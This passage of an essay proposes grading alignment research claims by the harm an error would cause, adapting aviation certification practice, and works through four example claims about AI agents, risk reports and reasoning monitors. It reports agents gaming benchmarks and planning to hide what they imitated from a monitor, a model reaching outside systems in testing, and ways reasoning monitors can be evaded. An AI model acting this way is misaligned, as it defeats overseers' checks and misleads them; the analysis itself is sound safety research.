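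Their precautions would also be useful when one AI system reviews another's research: a different design, different training data, different developers, and a rule that blocks the result when the two disagree. Most pairs of language models would probably not meet the training data condition. A sign reader also has one narrow job, while researchers make claims about models that can attempt almost anything.

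Regulators have been cautious. SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning, and in 2023 Dmitriev and colleagues thought the standard might take several more years. At the start of 2026, EASA's proposals on AI trustworthiness were still out for comment. The FAA's 2024 roadmap describes how the agency intends to approach the subject, but it doesn't give manufacturers a means of compliance.

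### What existing AI grades apply to

Several schemes already use levels for AI systems or for the people who audit them. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023 and modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, require stricter security and safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies a model's capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, with "High" and "Critical" as its main thresholds.

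Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. A higher level gives outsiders better grounds for believing what a developer says about its safety and security.

| Scheme | What it grades | What determines the grade |
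|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Levels | A model and the safeguards it needs | The model's dangerous capabilities |
| Preparedness Framework | A model's capability in one field | The harm that the capability could lead to |
| AI Assurance Levels | The audit of a developer | The auditor's access and thoroughness |
| Common Criteria | The evaluation of a product's security claims | The depth of evidence that the customer or market requires |

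Common Criteria comes closest to grading claims. The vendor describes the security its product provides, and a laboratory checks that description at one of seven levels. The design description can be informal at the second level but must be a formal specification at the seventh. However, the levels don't depend on the harm that would follow if the claims were false. Ferreira and colleagues report that American rules no longer let vendors choose a level and instead fix the requirements for each type of product. Fixed requirements could also suit common kinds of alignment claim, since they leave a developer less room to argue for an easier check.

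None of the schemes in the table grades a research claim by the harm an error would cause, but the developers' levels could help with that judgement. Suppose a developer concludes that a model falls below a dangerous capability threshold, and therefore releases it without the stronger safeguards. If the conclusion is wrong, the public gets a dangerous model with weak protection. The developer has already described that outcome in its framework, so it can put the research behind the conclusion in a high tier without a new theory of severity.

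## Grading four alignment research claims

The grading procedure below is an illustration, and no regulator, standards body or AI developer uses it. As in aviation, severity comes first and evidence second.

### The procedure

1. Write the claim precisely, with the model version, the settings and the conditions the researchers tested. "Our method reduces deception" is too vague to check.
2. Name the decision that relies on the claim. If there isn't one, the claim is Tier 4 and needs only a label saying that it is exploratory.
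3. State the worst credible result if the claim is false and the decision goes ahead.
4. Ask whether another safeguard would still prevent that result, and whether whatever made the claim false could disable the safeguard too.
5. Assign the tier.
6. List what the researchers have to show at that tier.
7. Name the people who may check it.
8. Decide what reopens the grade, such as a new model version, a new use of the claim, or an incident that the claim said was unlikely.

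| Tier | Worst credible result of relying on the claim if it is false |
|---|---|
| 1 | Many deaths, or an AI system that people can no longer control |
| 2 | Serious harm that people could notice and stop |
| 3 | Limited harm that people could undo, for example by withdrawing a product |
| 4 | None, because no safety decision rests on the claim |

A safeguard that passes step 4 lowers the grade by one tier at most. This is a convention, like the level reductions in ARP4754.

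### What each tier requires

| Requirement | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | DO-178C counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before the results | Written plan | Plan and a record of every attempt | The same, and a reviewer approves the plan | Planning objectives and planning review | Good |
| Trace from the claim to its data and code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Traces between requirements, code and tests | Good |
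| Rerun | By the authors | By another team | By outsiders, from the records alone | Rebuilding the program from its records | Weak |
| Search for untested conditions | Authors list them | Another team looks for more | Outsiders try to make the claim fail | Structural coverage | Weak |
| Review | By a colleague | By an independent team | By outsiders who can block the decision | Independence | Partial |
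| Qualification of any AI reviewer | Test on known errors | Test on errors the authors didn't choose | The same, and people repeat a sample of its reviews | Tool qualification | Weak |

Rebuilding a program from the same source code with the same compiler should give the same program. Training a model again usually gives a slightly different one, so someone has to judge how much difference is acceptable. A rerun on the same benchmark will also repeat any fault in the benchmark.

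The counterpart to structural coverage is the weakest in the table, because nobody can list every situation a language model might encounter the way a coverage tool can list every line of code the tests missed. Researchers can work through categories, such as longer conversations, other languages, or tasks the model identifies as possible tests, but they have to think of the categories themselves, and the search will still look complete if they forget one.

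Qualifying an AI reviewer has a similar problem. Planting known errors shows how often the reviewer catches errors of that kind, but gives little evidence about kinds nobody thought to plant.

DO-178C's independence requirement only partly applies to alignment research claims. Under DO-178C, a colleague can serve as the independent verifier because an aviation authority still makes the final decision. At Tier 1, the reviewers themselves need the power to reject a claim.

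These are the four claims and their grades:

| Claim | Decision that relies on it | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| AI research agents do better when they share their findings | None | 4 |
| AI agents found training methods that reduce ten alignment failures | Adding such a method to a small model's safety training | 3 |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 is low | Releasing the model and using it inside the company | 1 |
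| A monitor that reads a model's reasoning will catch dangerous plans during training | Starting or continuing a large training run | 1 |

### Agents that share their findings

Five agents worked on each alignment failure in parallel in the Anthropic Fellows study that Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents posted results to a shared forum and could read a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled.

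The researchers removed these parts one at a time to see which mattered. In each test, the agents tried to make a two-billion-parameter model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to go along with a user's mistaken belief. The agents closed 17.1% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score without the forum, and 23.3% with it. They closed 20.7% without the survey, and 29.4% with it. Removing internet access made no detectable difference.

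The finding belongs in Tier 4 because, if it is wrong, someone designing the next group of agents will waste some time. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive, which is all that Tier 4 requires.

The finding would need repeat runs before anyone relied on it for more. The two comparisons start from different scores, 23.3% and 29.4%, although the agents apparently had the forum and the survey in both cases. If those were two runs of the same setup, chance alone can change the score by about as much as removing the forum did.

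### Ten failures and their fixes

In its August 2026 public summary of the same study, Anthropic states the main result strongly, writing that for all ten failures Claude found fixes that improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

The paper supports a narrower claim. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method if the trained model did clearly worse on any of three tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. With only 200 or 300 questions in each test, a score has to fall by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points for the check to detect it. They write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

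Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any single drop could be due to chance, but if the training had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The real probability is higher because some of the cases share a starting model, but chance still looks like a poor explanation.

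A precise version of the claim would therefore be that the agents found training methods that reduced each of the ten failures on benchmarks, in open models with two to seven billion parameters, but probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. The obvious use today is to add one of the methods to a small model's usual safety training. The claim is Tier 3 because, if it is false, the model will lie or flatter more than its developer expects, and the developer can withdraw the model.

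The study does well on the plan and the trace. Before training a model, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text before the agent saw any results. One monitor checked that the code followed the rules, and another compared the code with the paper. An agent that edited its code afterwards needed a new approval.

The search for untested conditions was also fairly good, thanks to the hidden benchmarks and the audits. The audits used Petri, a tool in which one AI system converses with another to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden benchmarks varied in how closely they resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, the agents had optimised scores on a set of text adventure games, and the hidden benchmark was more games from the same collection. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which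 a developer would want to know.

The main gap concerns the AI reviewers. The agents, the monitor that approved their code, and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewer confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, an agent had just rerun the same model in the hope of a better score, and one lucky rerun reached the top three for its failure. The 39 cases don't show how many cheats the monitors missed. If the monitors caught half, there were 78 in total. Qualifying the monitors would require planting several kinds of cheats and counting how many the monitors caught.

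Chen and colleagues have already tried a more consequential use. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and let Sonnet create new training data for it. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. If a developer cited this result to justify shortening a powerful model's alignment training, the claim would move to Tier 1 and need different evidence.

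### Putting numbers on one decision

Suppose a company wants to use the agents' best method against deception in a customer-service model and drop its own honesty training. Dropping the training saves $1 million, which is B. If the method doesn't work on this model, the company expects to pay about $100 million in refunds and lawsuits, which is L. By the threshold from Rudner's argument, the probability that the method works has to be greater than:

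L / (L + B) = 100 / 101 = 99.0%

For this example, let losses below $10 million be Tier 3, losses from $10 million to $1 billion be Tier 2, and anything larger be Tier 1. The claim is then Tier 2. But the company has never had such a failure, and its estimate of the loss could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction:

| Loss if the claim is false | L/B | Probability required | Tier |
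|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 50% | 3 |
| $100 million | 100 | 99.0% | 2 |
| $10 billion | 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 |

The same claim with the same evidence could fall into any of three tiers. The highest would require nearly perfect evidence, while evidence only slightly better than chance would be enough for the lowest.

Taking an average doesn't help much, because the largest loss dominates it. If the $10 billion case has a 5% chance and the $100 million case has the other 95%, the average loss is:

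0.05 × $10,000 million + 0.95 × $100 million = $595 million

The required probability is then 99.8%. But the tier depends on the worst credible result, so the company would have to work at Tier 1 unless it could show that a $10 billion loss wasn't credible.

It may cost the company less to reduce the loss than to strengthen the evidence, and one way to reduce the loss is to detect the deception quickly. If the harm builds up steadily and the company finds it after one day instead of 100, the loss falls by a factor of about 100 while the saving stays nearly the same. Trying the model on only 1% of customers doesn't change the threshold by itself, because the saving shrinks in proportion to the loss and L/B stays the same.

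### The "low" risk rating for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests before release, states that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". This is a Tier 1 claim because, if it is wrong, a misaligned model could get wide access to Anthropic's own systems and interfere with the research that is supposed to detect it.

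Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into eight main claims, much like an assurance case, so a reviewer can see what the rating depends on. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being unlikely.

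The eight claims could also fail together. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight undetected. If that claim is false, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is weak evidence that there isn't any, and several of the other claims become less certain. Anthropic's own list of limitations begins with the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes, and also includes the possibility that models notice more often than expected that they are being evaluated.

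The rating has changed twice since June, and each change bears on a different requirement. Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 25 June because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the section it summarised. A routine check of the trace would have found the mismatch before publication. The second change was substantive, and shows how step 8 should work. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from very low to low because disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

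The incidents also cast doubt on part of the evidence, because Anthropic admits in its later account that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved using only the permitted targets. These should catch a repeat of the problem, but it is harder to say whether the audits would catch a different one. Anthropic acknowledges that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

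The published evidence falls furthest short of Tier 1 on outside review. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days. It tested how much the model might speed up AI research and stated that it did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In the system card, Anthropic remarks that external testing agreed with its findings. The remark refers to AI research ability, but the next sentence is about alignment risk, and a hurried reader could easily apply the remark to both.

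An outside review of the alignment argument is feasible, because Anthropic has published one before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the misalignment risk from the company's summer 2025 models was very low. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

The August 2026 report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. At Tier 1, that review would count only after someone had measured how often Claude finds errors planted in similar arguments. Claude is also an awkward reviewer because it may share whatever flaw the assessment overlooked. No outside reviewers with the power to delay the release examined the full alignment argument as it applies to Opus 5.5, and METR's evaluation was not meant to be such a review.

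### Reading a model's reasoning during training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, for deploying advanced AI systems. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well. These are harder to write because the model doesn't exist yet when the training run begins.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can have another AI system read that text for signs of trouble. A safety case for training could therefore rest partly on the claim that if the model plans something dangerous during the run, a monitor reading its reasoning will catch the plan in time for people to stop it. This wording is generic, not OpenAI's.

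There is already evidence of the danger during training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In August the company isolated its research systems more tightly, and it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) while it strengthened its safeguards.

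Isolation is the other safeguard to consider in step 4. If it would contain the model regardless of what the model was planning, the claim about monitoring could drop to Tier 2. But a model had already reached outside systems, so a developer would first have to show that the new barriers work. The two safeguards could also fail for the same reason, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software may also be good at working out what its monitor looks for. The claim stays in Tier 1 until someone has examined both points.

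There is evidence that reasoning text can reveal cheating. The monitors in the Fellows study read the agents' reasoning, and some of the agents that cheated wrote openly about it. One agent that kept rerunning the same model called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Another planned how to describe its training data so that the monitor wouldn't recognise the benchmark it had imitated. However, Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a Tier 1 claim has to cover models that do.

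Outsiders can study this evidence if developers let them. METR (2026) received the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its June evaluation, although OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

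Researchers could test the claim directly with cases like these. They would collect cheats that people had confirmed from the model's actions, show the monitor only the reasoning that came before each one, and count how many it missed. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% would require it to catch about 300 in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Even a perfect result would somewhat overstate the monitor's reliability, because the sample would contain only cheats that somebody had noticed, and those are probably the clumsier ones.

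Training can also make the test result out of date. If the scoring rewards or punishes what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless reasoning while behaving as before. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, that reasoning has been exposed to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot". Because each training step changes the model, the developer would also have to repeat the test at intervals and agree in advance on the miss rate at which it would stop the run.

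This claim therefore still lacks a miss rate measured on the model in training, which the developer keeps up to date, and records showing that the scoring did not apply to the reasoning. The cheats that monitors have caught so far can't provide either.

### How the grading could go wrong

A claim's tier should depend on the decision that relies on it, not on its topic. The finding about shared results came from work on sycophancy but belongs in Tier 4, while a paper on whether a logging tool loses records would be Tier 1 if a training run's only monitor depended on those logs. People in a hurry may grade by topic anyway, putting everything about deception in Tier 1 and everything about software tools in Tier 4. A grade with no decision named beside it is a sign of this mistake.

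Researchers who grade their own claims have the same incentive to grade low as aircraft manufacturers do. One sign of this would be a cluster of claims just below the tier at which outside review begins. A developer could check by asking a second group to grade a sample without seeing the original tiers. Suppose the second group takes 50 claims that the researchers placed in Tier 2 and moves 12 up to Tier 1 and one down to Tier 3. If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, at least 12 of the 13 changes would be upward in only about one in 600 samples, so the researchers' grades would be too low for carelessness alone to explain.

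Reusing a result without regrading it is easier to spot, because the claim will usually be older than the model it supports. The rating for Opus 5.5 is a borderline case. The August report deals mainly with Mythos 5 and an internal model, has a separate section on other models, and came out before Opus 5.5 did. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was as good as Mythos 5.1 at AI research, or slightly better, so carrying the rating over may be reasonable. But similar ability doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Those tests concern misuse, not hidden aims, but they show why a regrade should recheck whichever of the eight claims depend on how a particular model behaves.

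A team can also complete the whole checklist by freezing a plan, linking every figure to its data, rerunning the code and collecting two signatures, without anyone trying to prove the claim wrong. When this happens, the checks never lead reviewers to narrow a claim, withdraw it or move it to another tier.

Planting some false claims among the real ones would show how much the checks are worth. Suppose that 90% of claims are true, that every true claim passes, and that reviewers also pass four of every ten false ones. The probability that a claim is true once it has passed is:

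0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 95.7%

That would be enough for the customer-service model if a mistake cost $1 million, but not if it cost $100 million.
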